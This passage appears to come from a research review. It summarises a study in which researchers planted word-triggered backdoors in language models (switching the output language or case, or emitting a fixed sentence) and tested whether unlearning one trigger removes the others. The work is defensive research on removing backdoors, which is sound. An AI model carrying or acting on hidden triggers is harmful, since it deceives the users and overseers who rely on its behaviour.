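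A different approach is to train against a known backdoor and hope that unknown ones disappear with it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words, in each of six models. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested whether the others still worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. So did removing the backdoors that changed the text to uppercase or lowercase.

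Training on clean text alone did not weaken the backdoors, so the benefit came from training the model to ignore a real trigger. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately plant backdoors and then remove them, because the training might also disable an attacker's. But two of the eight backdoors, which made the model write a fixed sentence, almost always survived the removal of other kinds.
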